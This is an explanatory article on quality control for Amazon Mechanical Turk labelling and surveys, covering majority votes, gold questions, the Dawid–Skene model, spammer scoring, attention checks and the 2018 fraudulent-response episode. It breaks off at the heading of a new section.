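# Annotation quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk: aggregation, gold questions and spammers

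## 2005 to 2009: Mechanical Turk, repeated labels and gold questions

Amazon Mechanical Turk was a website where people and organisations paid strangers, usually a few cents at a time, for small jobs that computers did badly, such as labelling a photograph or judging whether a search result was relevant. Amazon launched it in November 2005 and shut it on September 30, 2026, according to its closing notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Machine-learning researchers used it to buy training data, and social scientists used it to find people to answer their surveys. Neither group knew who was doing the work. Some workers clicked at random, and researchers could not tell a random click from a considered one by looking at it.

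### How the marketplace worked

Vendors kept uploading separate pages for the same product to Amazon, and the company's engineers could not write software that reliably spotted the duplicates. They built Mechanical Turk so that Amazon employees could look for them in spare moments, and later opened the site to outsiders and added payment. Silberman and Irani ran Turkopticon, a site where workers reviewed the people who hired them. Their paper *Operating an employer reputation system* recounts this history and describes the market's rules in detail.

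On Mechanical Turk, requesters posted units of work called Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs, for workers to complete. The requester wrote a form, set a price, and chose how many different workers should answer each HIT. Workers browsed the listings and chose which HITs to do. Most HITs paid less than fifty cents, and Amazon also charged the requester a commission.

After a worker submitted an answer, the requester approved or rejected it. Approval released the payment. The requester could reject an answer for any reason, pay nothing and still use it. If the requester did nothing, Amazon approved the work automatically within 30 days.

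Amazon tracked each worker's approval rate, the share of submitted tasks that requesters had accepted, and requesters could exclude workers below a chosen rate. Some also required a minimum number of approved tasks. By the late 2010s, about 19% of tasks had this second requirement, and they paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 across the platform. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* uses the term "Qualification Labour" for the badly paid work that newcomers had to do first to qualify.

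The approval rate was an obviously flawed measure of quality because it recorded only how often requesters refused to pay. If a requester never checked the answers, careless work was approved automatically after thirty days and slightly improved the worker's record.

Requesters could also set a qualification test, which workers took unpaid. In autumn 2006 Su, Pavlov and colleagues tried such tests for Yahoo on Mechanical Turk, which they called "System M" in their paper, *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data*. In one job, workers decided whether two business listings described the same hotel. When the job admitted only workers with a perfect test score, 14 people took six hours to answer 300 questions, and the majority answer was right 82% of the time. With no test, 32 people finished in under an hour, and the majority answer was right 77.7% of the time. In another job, sorting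 products into adult and children's, the untested workers did best, because four accurate people happened to supply 69% of the answers. Across the jobs, test scores had little correlation with later accuracy.

### The price of checking

To check a worker's answer about whether a web page is pornographic, someone has to open the page and look, which repeats the whole job. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a talk on this task, reported that an undergraduate intern labelled 200 sites an hour for $15, while Mechanical Turk workers together labelled 2,500 an hour for $12. That is 7.5 cents a site for the intern and about half a cent for the workers. Having the intern check every answer would have cost some fifteen times as much as buying the answers, and the workers would have been unnecessary because the intern would be labelling every site anyway.

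The cheap alternative was to let workers check each other.

### Majority vote

Give the same item to several workers and keep the most common answer. If the question has two possible answers, *n* is odd, and each worker is right with probability *p* independently of the others, then the majority is right with probability

$$q = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* of the *n* workers are right, and the sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) started their analysis of repeated labelling from this formula, written slightly differently.

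If each worker is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right with probability 0.784, which is the sum of 0.343 for all three being right and 0.441 for exactly two. With five workers, the probability rises to 0.837. If each worker is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the instructions mislead them, the vote is right with probability 0.352 for three workers and 0.317 for five. Voting therefore improves accuracy only when each worker is right more than half the time; it reduces accuracy below that point and has no effect at exactly half.

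The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently, and the Yahoo experiment shows how much its predictions depend on that assumption. On the untested hotel job, single answers were right 76% of the time. By the formula, at least two of three answers should have been right 85% of the time, but Su and colleagues got 77.7%. When they bought five answers per question, each 73.5% accurate, the majority should have been right 88% of the time, but they got 75%. The most likely explanation is that some pairs of listings confused several workers at once, and adding votes doesn't correct a mistake that workers share.

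Workers also differ in accuracy. If three workers are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best worker alone. A requester who knew which worker was best could use only that one and save two thirds of the money.

Su and colleagues told workers that they would pay only for answers that agreed with the majority, and they paid nobody when no majority formed. The rule was easy to automate, but a worker who was right when the others were wrong lost the one-cent payment and had a rejection added to their record.

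### Gold questions

A requester can find out which workers are accurate by mixing in gold questions, which are items whose answers are already known. Workers cannot tell these from the rest, and the requester needs an expert to answer only the gold questions rather than the thousands of other items.

Five gold questions stop most workers who flip a coin on yes/no questions, since such a worker passes all five with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But spammers, workers whose answers carry no information about the truth, did not have to flip coins. In Ipeirotis's web-page task about 85% of sites were harmless, and the easiest strategy was to answer "harmless" every time. If the requester draws gold questions at random from the same pool, a worker who does this passes all five with probability 0.85⁵, or 44%. An honest worker who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of page passes with probability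 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the test lets the spammer through more often than the honest worker.

The requester can fix this by choosing gold questions that cover the rare class. If two of the five are pornographic, a worker who always answers "harmless" gets three right and fails. The requester can then lower the pass mark to four out of five, which the honest worker reaches 74% of the time. The coin-flipper now passes 19% of the time, which is too often, and only more gold questions can fix that. With twenty questions, half from each class, and a pass mark of fourteen, the honest worker passes about 91% of the time and the coin-flipper about 6%. But the requester pays for those twenty answers and learns nothing new from them, and many workers did not answer many more than twenty questions in total.

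### Five language tasks for $25.82

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) compared Mechanical Turk workers' labels with existing expert labels on five language tasks. They bought ten labels for every item, each from a different account, although one person could hold several accounts in breach of the rules. The experiment's 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

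| Task | Labels | Cost | Result with ten labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a news headline | 7,000 | $2.00 | Four workers matched one expert on average |
| Rate how similar two words are | 300 | $0.20 | Correlation of 0.952 with the reference scores |
| Textual entailment: does one sentence follow from another? | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% correct |
| Which of two events came first? | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct |
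| Which sense of "president" is meant? | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct |

In the entailment task, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". Experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of such pairs, and the majority vote of ten workers fell slightly below that range.

For the emotion task, six experts had scored each headline for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. Snow and colleagues measured how well one expert's scores correlated with those of the other experts, then found how many workers' scores they had to average to match it. One worker did clearly worse than one expert. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven, surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear. Across all the ratings, the average was four workers. At the prices paid, that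 is 875 expert-equivalent labels per dollar.

The number is striking, but the experts were sometimes easy to match. On surprise, their correlation with each other was only 0.46. The test also compares the average of several workers with a single expert, and an average of four experts would presumably have beaten the average of four workers.

The workers' labels were also useful as training data. On five of the seven scales, a simple program trained on one set of workers' emotion labels did better than one trained on a single expert's. Snow and colleagues suggested that this was because one expert's bias affects all of that expert's labels, while a set from many workers mixes different biases. This is weaker evidence than the rest because all the programs performed poorly, with average correlations below 0.2.

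On the "president" task, the workers' majority disagreed with the expert label on one item out of 177. The sentence began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", and the expert label identified him as the head of a company. Nine out of ten workers disagreed. After Snow and colleagues corrected the expert label, the workers' score was 100%.

Errors in reference answers matter for gold questions, because a worker who answers a faulty one correctly is marked wrong. The Yahoo experiment also had such an error. Its reference answer for the model name of a pair of children's shoes included the brand, "adidas", which most workers had correctly left out.

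Snow and colleagues then used the expert labels to weight the votes. If a worker's accuracy on gold items is *a*, the simple version gives that worker's vote the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% worker outvotes five 60% workers. A worker who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A worker who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the opposite answer.

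This version still gives a weight of 1.73 to a worker who always answers "harmless", because that worker is 85% accurate. The version that Snow and colleagues ran fixes this. It keeps a confusion matrix for each worker, a table of how often the worker gives each label to items of each true class, and weights an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two classes. A worker who always answers "harmless" is equally likely to do so for either class, so the ratio is one, its logarithm is zero, and the vote has no effect.

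Weighting raised accuracy over a plain majority vote by 4.0% on entailment and 3.4% on the order of events, averaged over two to ten labels per item. A similar correction for the emotion ratings gained 0.6%. These gains are useful, but they relied on expert answers for 95% of the items, which Snow and colleagues used to fit the weights in each round of testing. A requester with a few dozen gold questions would have had much rougher estimates of each worker, and probably a smaller gain. Other researchers later estimated the same tables without gold questions, using the pattern of agreement between workers.

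### Another label or a new item?

Ten labels per item is fine for an experiment, but a requester building a training set has a fixed budget, so each extra label on an old item leaves one fewer for new items. Sheng and colleagues asked when relabeling an old item is a better use of the budget than labeling a new one.

"Get Another Label?" (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) took twelve existing data sets, hid the labels, and simulated workers who gave the true label with probability *p* and the wrong one otherwise. A standard classifier was then trained on the results. On a data set of some 8,000 mushrooms, with *p* at 0.6 and 100 mushrooms to start with, buying more labels for those same mushrooms improved the classifier more than labelling new ones. With *p* at 0.8 and 50 mushrooms, labelling new ones worked better, because repeated votes soon made all fifty labels correct and fifty mushrooms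 were too few to learn from even with correct labels.

This comparison treats the items as free, but often somebody has to collect the photographs or clean up the records. If a label costs one unit and preparing an item costs three, an item costs four units with one label and eight with five. A requester who buys five labels per item gets half as many items for the same money, and at *p* = 0.6 the majority label is right only 68% of the time instead of 60%. Even so, five labels gave the better classifier on eleven of the twelve data sets and tied on the other. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010), a longer version of the study, showed that the advantage grows as items get more expensive.

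Ipeirotis later summarized this as a rule of thumb. He advised requesters to get one label per item and spend the money on more items if workers are at least 85% accurate, and to get several labels per item if workers are around 60% to 70% accurate. The rule doesn't cover accuracies between about 70% and 85%, where the better choice depends on how many items the requester already has and what new ones cost.

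Some items need more labels than others. Sheng and colleagues found that choosing items for extra labels by how mixed their existing labels are fails, because the same few items keep getting chosen. If workers are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 votes for one label and 400 for the other still counts as very mixed, even though the majority label is almost certainly correct. Meanwhile, an item that three workers all gave the same wrong label shows no disagreement, so it gets no extra labels.

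Estimating the chance that an item's current majority label is wrong was an effective way to choose which items to relabel. With no prior knowledge of the workers' accuracy, that chance is 31% after a two-to-one vote and under 2% after a five-to-zero vote. Sheng and colleagues combined this estimate with the classifier's own uncertainty about each item. At *p* = 0.6, this raised the classifier's average accuracy to 79.5%, from 73.7% when every item got labels in turn.

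All of these results came from simulated workers who were equally good, made independent mistakes, and found every item equally hard. Sheng and colleagues listed these assumptions as limits of their study. The hotel listings suggest that real votes were less informative than simulated ones, which would somewhat favor labeling new items over collecting repeated labels.

### When there is no right answer

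Voting and gold questions both rely on each item having a correct label. But many requesters wanted opinions, and a worker who disagrees with everyone else may be sincere. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) faced this problem in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, when they paid workers five cents per rating to judge the quality of Wikipedia articles. They also had ratings of the same fourteen articles from Wikipedia administrators, experienced volunteers who help run the site.

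In their first attempt, workers rated each article on several seven-point scales and wrote a comment on how to improve it. Of the 210 comments, 48.6% were useless, such as "None", "well written", or one sentence pasted under every article. Almost a third of the ratings took less than a minute, hardly long enough to read the article. The workers' ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the administrators' ratings, which could be chance with only fourteen articles. But eight of the 58 workers produced 73% of the suspect responses.

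In their second attempt, Kittur and colleagues put four questions with checkable answers before the rating. Workers had to count the article's references, images and sections, and summarize it in four to six keywords. Faking convincing answers took about as much effort as answering properly, which required workers to more or less look through the article. Workers were also warned that someone might check their answers. Invalid responses fell to 2.5%, and the correlation with the administrators' ratings rose to 0.66.

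The fall in junk is too large to be chance, although the two figures measure slightly different things, since a list of keywords is easier to get right than a suggestion for improvement. The evidence for a better match with the administrators is much weaker, because fourteen articles are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.50 from one of 0.66. People certainly spent longer on the task, with the median time rising from a minute and a half to just over four minutes. The payment stayed at five cents, so a typical worker's pay fell from about $2.00 an hour to about 73 cents.

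## 2010 to 2017: estimating each worker's errors

Snow and colleagues needed expert labels to work out how much weight to give each worker's vote. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already shown how to estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers. They dealt with patient records, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient and nobody can look up the right one. Requesters on Mechanical Turk had the same problem with workers in place of doctors.

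### The Dawid–Skene model

If a requester knew the true labels, simple counting would give each worker's confusion matrix. If the requester knew the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probable labels. The Dawid–Skene model starts with a guess at the labels and goes back and forth:

1. Take a majority vote on every item as a first guess.
2. Treating the current labels as true, estimate each worker's confusion matrix and the class priors, which are the shares of all items that belong to each class.
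3. From those estimates, recompute the probability that each item belongs to each class.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the numbers barely change.

Suppose a worker has labelled 15 web pages that currently count as pornographic, and called 12 of them pornographic. The entry in that worker's confusion matrix for labelling pornographic pages correctly is 12/15, or 0.8. After the first round the labels are probabilities, so a page with a 74% chance of being pornographic counts as 0.74 of a pornographic page and 0.26 of a harmless one.

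Step 3 uses the formula

$$P(\text{class } k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_j}$$

Here π<sub>k</sub> is the class prior, *y<sub>j</sub>* is the label from worker *j*, and θ is the probability that this worker gives that label to an item of class *k*. The requester calculates the product for each class and divides each product by the sum across all classes.

Take a page from a pool that is 85% harmless and 15% pornographic. Three spammers, who call every page harmless, label it harmless. Two workers who are right 80% of the time on both kinds of page call it pornographic. The majority vote is "harmless", three to two. In the model, a spammer says "harmless" with probability 1 whatever the page contains, so the three spammers multiply both products by 1 and change nothing:

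- Pornographic: 0.15 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.096
- Harmless: 0.85 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.034

The page is pornographic with probability 0.096/0.130, or 74%.

The confusion matrices in this example have to come from other pages, where honest workers were in the majority. If the same three spammers had labelled every page, the first majority vote would have marked every page harmless, and step 2 would have had no pornographic pages to count. The model also fits the data equally well with the names of the two classes swapped throughout, which makes every good worker look like a bad one. Starting from the majority vote selects one of these two solutions by assuming that the crowd is mostly right. Gold questions help with both problems, because the requester can hold their labels at the known answers and let the loop estimate the rest.

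### Spammers and biased workers

A requester who wants to block bad workers needs to reduce each worker's confusion matrix to one number. Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) pointed out in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* that the error rate, the obvious choice, does not separate errors the requester can reverse from those that are irreversible.

Ipeirotis gave three examples in the 2011 talk on web pages. By error rate, the spammer who calls everything harmless (15%) beats the honest worker who is right 80% of the time (20%). (The slide's sum for the honest worker has a misprint, 85% where the share of pornographic pages, 15%, should be, but the total is right.)

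The third example was the chief executive of AdSafe, a company that classified web pages for advertisers. Pages could be rated general audience, parental guidance, restricted or pornographic. The chief executive was stricter than everyone else, rating 80% of general-audience pages "parental guidance" and every parental-guidance page "restricted". If 85% of pages are for a general audience and each of the other three classes has 5%, the chief executive's error rate is 73%.

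Most of these errors are easy to undo. When this person says "parental guidance", the page is certainly for a general audience. Only "restricted" is ambiguous, since it is equally likely to mean parental guidance or restricted. That rating covers 10% of pages, so a requester who translates the answers gets 5% of them wrong instead of 73%. Ipeirotis and colleagues therefore translated first and scored afterwards. They turned each answer into class probabilities with Bayes' rule, computed the expected cost of the mistakes that remained, and compared it with a spammer's:

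$$\text{quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{expected cost of the worker}}{\text{expected cost of a spammer}}$$

Suppose two classes are equally common and every mistake has a penalty of 1. After the 80% worker answers, the classes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the requester picks the likelier one and is wrong 20% of the time. After a spammer answers, the requester can only guess and is wrong half the time. The worker's quality is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

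This calculation uses the definition of expected cost from a later working paper by Wang and Ipeirotis (2013), *A Framework for Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing*. The 2011 slides define it as if the requester picked a class at random according to the probabilities instead of taking the more likely one. Under that definition, the cost is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the same worker scores 0.36.

The two definitions differ more when one class is rare. If 85% of pages are harmless, a page is still 59% likely to be harmless after the 80% worker votes "pornographic", so the requester would label it harmless whatever this worker said. The later definition therefore gives the honest worker a score of zero, the same as a spammer, while the slides' definition gives 0.22. Zero seems wrong, since two such workers outvoted three spammers above. The problem mostly disappears if the requester weights each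 kind of mistake by a realistic estimate of how bad it is. If missing a pornographic page is five times as bad as a false alarm, as an advertiser might well think, the later definition gives the honest worker 0.57.

Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* (2011), avoided the class priors altogether. If α is the share of pornographic pages that a worker labels correctly and β is the share of harmless pages, their score is

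$$S = (\alpha + \beta - 1)^2$$

A worker who always says "harmless" has α = 0 and β = 1 and scores zero. A worker who flips a coin also scores zero. The 80% worker scores 0.36 no matter how rare pornography is. A worker who is always wrong scores 1, which is reasonable because the requester can reverse every answer. With more than two classes, the score measures how much the rows of the confusion matrix differ, since a spammer's rows are all the same. Raykar and Yu acknowledged that an advantage of the cost-based score is that it can treat some mistakes as worse than others.

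### Removing spammers and placing the next label

The Dawid–Skene model gives spammers little weight when there are enough items, but with few items some spammers look accurate by chance. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) introduced a stricter version called SpEM. It pulls each worker's estimated error rates towards those of a spammer, but less strongly for workers whose answers justify it. It then removes the workers who still look like spammers and repeats the estimation.

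They tested SpEM on simulated workers, five good ones and up to 100 spammers, who each labelled the same 100 items. SpEM identified almost 90% of the spammers, while the ordinary model, with a cutoff on its estimates, identified about 40%. SpEM's labels were only slightly more accurate, and with more items the ordinary model was just as accurate. SpEM was therefore mainly useful for saving money, since a requester who finds the spammers early can stop paying them.

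A requester can also use the same probabilities to choose which item to label next. Sheng and colleagues had already requested extra labels for the items whose majority label was most likely to be wrong, but their method treated all workers as equally good and all mistakes as equally bad. *Cost-Effective Quality Assurance in Crowd Labeling* (Wang, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2017) proposed several rules for choosing an item each time a new worker arrives.

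One simple rule is to get the next label for the item with the highest expected cost of misclassification. Suppose again that a missed pornographic page costs 5 and a false alarm costs 1. The page that is 74% likely to be pornographic has an expected cost of 0.26 if it is classified as pornographic. A page that is only 8% likely to be pornographic has an expected cost of 0.40 if it is classified as harmless, so it gets the next label even though its class is less in doubt. In simulations and on real data, Wang and colleagues reached their target quality with significantly fewer labels than existing rules needed.

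### Comparisons on real data

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter tried the Dawid–Skene model on a hard language task. They used about 1,000 sentences for each of 45 common English words, such as "help", "date" and "window". Workers chose the word's meaning in each sentence from a list of dictionary senses, sometimes more than twenty. Trained students had already labelled most of these sentences, usually one student per sentence, and on some words they had agreed with each other less than half the time.

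The requesters paid 228 workers for up to 25 labels per sentence. They admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 20,000 completed HITs, so the workers were not a random sample of the site. For 42 of the 45 words, the model assigned a probability above 99% to at least 80% of its labels. Each finished label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 from the students.

The confusion matrices also showed biases that a vote would have hidden. One worker overused the first sense of "help", and when this worker chose it, the true sense was often the sixth. These wrong answers were still informative, as the chief executive's ratings were.

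This study doesn't establish that the model was more accurate than a plain vote. There was no independent answer key, and the students' labels matched the workers' most common answer more often than they matched the model. Passonneau and Carpenter preferred the model partly because Snow and colleagues had found that weighting works better than voting, and partly because it attaches a probability to every label. The second reason is better, because users can leave out doubtful labels if the probabilities are accurate.

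In 2017 Zheng, Li and colleagues, in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, compared 17 methods on five real data sets, four of which included labels with fixed choices:

| Task | Items | Answers per item | Workers | Average worker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two products the same? | 8,315 | 3 | 176 | 79% |
| Is this tweet positive about the company? | 1,000 | 20 | 85 | 79% |
| How relevant is this document to the topic? | 20,232 | 4.9 | 766 | 53% |
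| How adult is this website? | 11,040 | 8.4 | 825 | 65% |

The fifth data set was the emotion ratings that Snow and colleagues had collected. The methods included majority vote, the Dawid–Skene model, several extensions of it, and simpler models that give each worker a single accuracy instead of a table of error rates. No method was consistently the best, and the ranking changed from one data set to the next. A requester therefore could not rely on a published comparison to identify the best method for a new task.

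In the product task, about 88% of pairs were different products, so a program or spammer that always answered "different" would be about 88% accurate but find no duplicates. Zheng and colleagues therefore also used a measure that combines the share of true duplicates a method finds with the share of its reported duplicates that are real.

### Where the model goes wrong

The model multiplies the workers' probabilities together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent given the true class. Suppose three workers, each 80% accurate, agree on an item with two equally likely classes. Under the model, the chance that they are right is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. If the three always make the same mistakes, the second and third answers add no information and the true chance is 80%. Passonneau and Carpenter reported shared mistakes of this kind from another project, in which several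 annotators missed the same hard-to-spot names. Their own 99% figures are hard to take literally for the same reason, since the mistakes of 25 workers reading one confusing sentence are probably not fully independent.

Some of the methods that Zheng and colleagues compared try to fix this by giving each item a difficulty. In one of them, the chance that a worker of quality *q* answers item *i* correctly is

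$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d_i q}}$$

where a higher *d<sub>i</sub>* means an easier item. As an item gets harder, a decent worker's chance falls towards one half, but it never goes below that because *d<sub>i</sub>* is always positive. The formula can describe an item on which workers guess. It can't describe a misleading one, on which most careful workers give the same wrong answer, and a misleading item does the most damage to a vote.

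The model also needs enough labels from each worker. In all five data sets, most workers labeled few items and a small number labeled many. A worker who labels 20 web pages will see about three pornographic ones. An honest worker who is right 80% of the time has a 51% chance of getting all three right and a 10% chance of getting at most one right. If they get all three right, their confusion matrix has a zero for calling a pornographic page harmless, so a single "harmless" vote from them would rule out pornography no matter how everyone else voted. Passonneau and Carpenter added a small fraction to every count, which prevents such zeros but doesn't improve the estimate.

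In simulations by Raykar and Yu, majority vote, the Dawid–Skene model and SpEM produced about equally good labels when each worker labelled only a few items. When one class was very rare, majority vote seemed to do better than both models, because they had too few examples to estimate how workers labelled items in that class. This is a problem because lazy spammers also do best when a class is rare. For ranking workers, Raykar and Yu recommended using the low end of a 95% confidence interval for each score, so that a worker with few labels could not reach the top by luck.

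Finally, the model assumes that every item has one true class, which caused trouble with the word "meet". In 19% of its sentences, the students chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need", while the workers' most common choice was "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of the dictionary no longer had the workers' sense. The two definitions were apparently too close to separate, so more labels would have raised the model's confidence in the more common answer without identifying the right one.

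The AdSafe example has a similar problem. The model treats the strict ratings as biased and converts them to the crowd's standard, but an advertiser who buys labels from AdSafe might want the strict one. Agreement among workers can't establish whose line between "general audience" and "parental guidance" is right, so the requester has to decide, for instance by writing gold questions that follow the intended rule.

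### Rejecting workers by score

Raykar and Yu suggested that a marketplace could use such scores to give good workers bonuses and deny payment to spammers. Denying payment on Mechanical Turk put a rejection on the worker's record, so a worker with a wrong score could lose later jobs as well as a few cents. The honest worker who happened to get one pornographic page out of three right, for example, would have a spammer score of about 0.02 if their record on harmless pages was average.

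Ipeirotis found that telling workers their scores led to strange conversations. Some workers were furious, and one, quoted in the talk, wrote "Stop trying to reject me with your stupid 'scores'!" Others scored 92% and wanted to know what they were doing wrong.

The angry workers had a point, because they had no way to appeal. Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), a report by workers and academics, collected accounts of "mass rejections", in which a requester rejected all or most of a worker's HITs at once. Amazon had no process for checking whether the rejected work was bad, and the rejections stayed on the worker's record indefinitely. One worker lost payment for about 57 HITs, and their approval rate fell to 96%. To reach 99%, they needed a total of about 5,700 submitted tasks, and they still had about 5,000 to go.

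The same worker had asked the requester whether a blurry but recognizable picture of a tiger counted as a tiger, and got no answer. If they disagreed about this, the worker was biased in the technical sense, and the requester could have corrected the labels and used them. Turkopticon does not say how these requesters decided what to reject, so the accounts are evidence of how much a wrong rejection harmed workers, but not of how often statistical scores caused one.

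Ipeirotis objected to pass marks for a different reason. Good workers have no incentive to do better than the pass mark, and mediocre workers whose labels are still useful get thrown out. The talk proposed paying by estimated quality instead. Workers who meet the requester's standard get the full price, and the others get a share that depends on how many workers of the same quality it would take to meet the standard together.

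If a yes/no task requires 94% accuracy and the full price is five cents, a majority vote needs five workers who are each right 80% of the time, and each would earn a fifth of the price, or one cent. With workers who are right 70% of the time, it needs fifteen, and each would earn a fifteenth, or a third of a cent. The requester pays the same total for the finished label in every case. Wang and colleagues later developed the idea into a measure of how much money each label from a given worker is worth, and proposed it as a basis for fair pay.

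This is kinder than rejection, because a mediocre worker gets some pay and keeps a clean record. The pay scale is still harsh, and "fair" here means fair to the requester. The 70% worker earns a third as much as the 80% worker but may have spent just as long on the page. Payment also depends on the same confusion matrix, so the pay of a worker with twenty labels would depend largely on luck. The 2011 slides listed a version that adjusts for this risk as "coming soon".

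Ipeirotis also tried giving workers no score at all. When a worker seemed to be answering badly, the site frustrated them with slow-loading images and fake error messages, shown at random to hide the cause. Workers who answered well got more varied tasks. Spammers soon left, though 15% of them started to submit good work, and some of those might have improved anyway. The delays did not work on automated programs. An honest worker whom the model had misjudged would have had even less to appeal against, because the site would have seemed broken.

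## 2009 to 2020: attention checks in surveys and the 2018 bot scare

Opinion surveys have no correct answers, so majority votes and the Dawid–Skene model did not help with them. Keeping only the majority's answer would erase the differences a survey is supposed to measure. Psychologists and political scientists who ran surveys on Mechanical Turk therefore had to judge the respondents instead of their answers, mostly by testing whether they were reading the survey.

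### Attention checks

The best-known attention check was first used on university students. In *Instructional manipulation checks*, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) placed a block of text above an ordinary-looking question about sports. An instruction hidden in the text told participants to ignore the question and click on the title. Anyone who picked a sport or just pressed "continue" failed.

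Of 213 participants at New York University, 46% failed the attention check. They had all also said what they would pay for a soda on a hot beach, with the seller being a run-down grocery store for some and a fancy resort for the others. Earlier research had found that people offer the resort more, but the full sample showed no such effect. Participants who passed the check did show it, offering $3.04 to the resort and $2.05 to the store. Those who failed offered $2.43 to the resort and $3.05 to the store, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their offers also varied so much that including them roughly quadrupled the variance.

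To test whether people who fail such checks simply think differently about prices, Oppenheimer and colleagues had 144 new participants keep taking the check until they passed. Fifty failed the first time. Once they had read the instructions, these fifty offered $3.23 to the resort and $2.13 to the store, much like everyone else. Most of them had apparently failed because they weren't reading, which is a good argument for giving people a second try before deleting their answers.

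An attention check works like a gold question, except that passing it shows only that the respondent read that one item. Researchers used several other kinds:

- An instructed answer tells the respondent what to choose. Ryan (2020), in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, asked people to show that they were reading by ticking both "extremely interested" and "very interested".
- An impossible item has only one sensible answer. A common one asked whether the respondent had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television.
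- A consistency check asks for the same fact twice. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, asked for the respondent's year of birth early in the survey and their age near the end.
- A cultural check tests whether people come from where they claim. One showed a picture of an eggplant, which is a "brinjal" in Indian English.
- An open question asks for a sentence in the respondent's own words, for instance about the most important meal of the day.

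### Approval rates and practised workers

Many researchers also admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. In a 2014 experiment, psychologists paid 694 American workers 50 cents each to fill in a personality survey; 458 had approval rates above 95% and 236 had lower ones. About 70% of each group got three attention checks. One check asked about having a fatal heart attack, and one in six low-approval workers reported one. Only 2.6% of the high-approval workers failed any of the checks, compared with 33.9% of the low-approval workers.

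The high-approval workers gave equally consistent answers with and without the checks, so the psychologists concluded that the approval filter made checks unnecessary. But one of the three checks was the sports question, which was already several years old. For a second experiment they wrote new checks, such as a photograph of six people with a hidden instruction to answer "seven". At least one new check was failed by 20% of experienced high-approval workers and 29% of those with 100 or fewer completed HITs. The new checks may have been harder, since one required some arithmetic, but the higher failure rate suggests that practice had helped workers pass the old ones. Workers who passed the new checks also answered two of three questionnaires more consistently than those who failed, which weakens the claim that checks add nothing.

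The result for newcomers has another problem. According to TurkPrime (2018), a company whose software helped researchers run studies on the site, Amazon gave every worker with up to 100 completed HITs an approval rate of 100%, regardless of how many of those HITs requesters had rejected. The newcomers' "high approval" was therefore automatic. To avoid this, researchers commonly required at least 100 completed HITs as well as a high approval rate.

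Experienced workers had plenty of chances to learn the checks. TurkPrime estimated that 1% of workers did 21% of all HITs and that 10% did 74%. Kennedy and colleagues avoided the hidden-instruction format because regular survey-takers recognized it too easily. They didn't think workers were generally careless, and cited several comparisons, including one by Hauser and Schwarz, in which Mechanical Turk samples gave better data than students. But once everyone knows a check, passing it no longer shows that a worker is careful.

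### August 2018

On August 7, 2018, a researcher asked a Facebook group for psychologists whether anyone else had noticed a drop in data quality. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) identifies the researcher as Max Hui Bai, a graduate student at the University of Minnesota. Many others had noticed the drop too, and the third reply read "maybe a machine?"

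The suspicious respondents often answered open questions with "GOOD STUDY" or "NICE". TurkPrime reported that their map coordinates, which survey software records automatically, also pointed to the same few places in different researchers' data: a lake in Kansas, a forest in Venezuela and a square in Buffalo, New York.

Five days after Bai's question, Ryan (2018) published *Data contamination on MTurk*, a detailed analysis of one affected experiment. Tim Ryan and Yanna Krupnikov had collected 1,097 responses in July for a study of political advertising. Sixty-eight came from the Buffalo location, and 47 of those gave their age as exactly 30. All but one of the 47 said they were male, and the other skipped the question. About two thirds of the 47 left the comment "good". All 47 went through a timed sorting test so fast that their scores were unusable.

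Some of the answers must have come from a person. One respondent wrote that the fictional candidate taught history at a high school in Statesville, a detail from the experiment's video. The same respondent mentioned the candidate's resignation, which was in material for a different experimental group, and so had probably also seen the study through another account. Other accounts gave identical answers about breakfast at the same time. Ryan concluded that people were answering with help from software, and that at least 9.38% of the responses were fraudulent. However, one person could have produced the identical breakfast answers with little software, by pasting the same sentence into two browser windows.

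### What a repeated location proves

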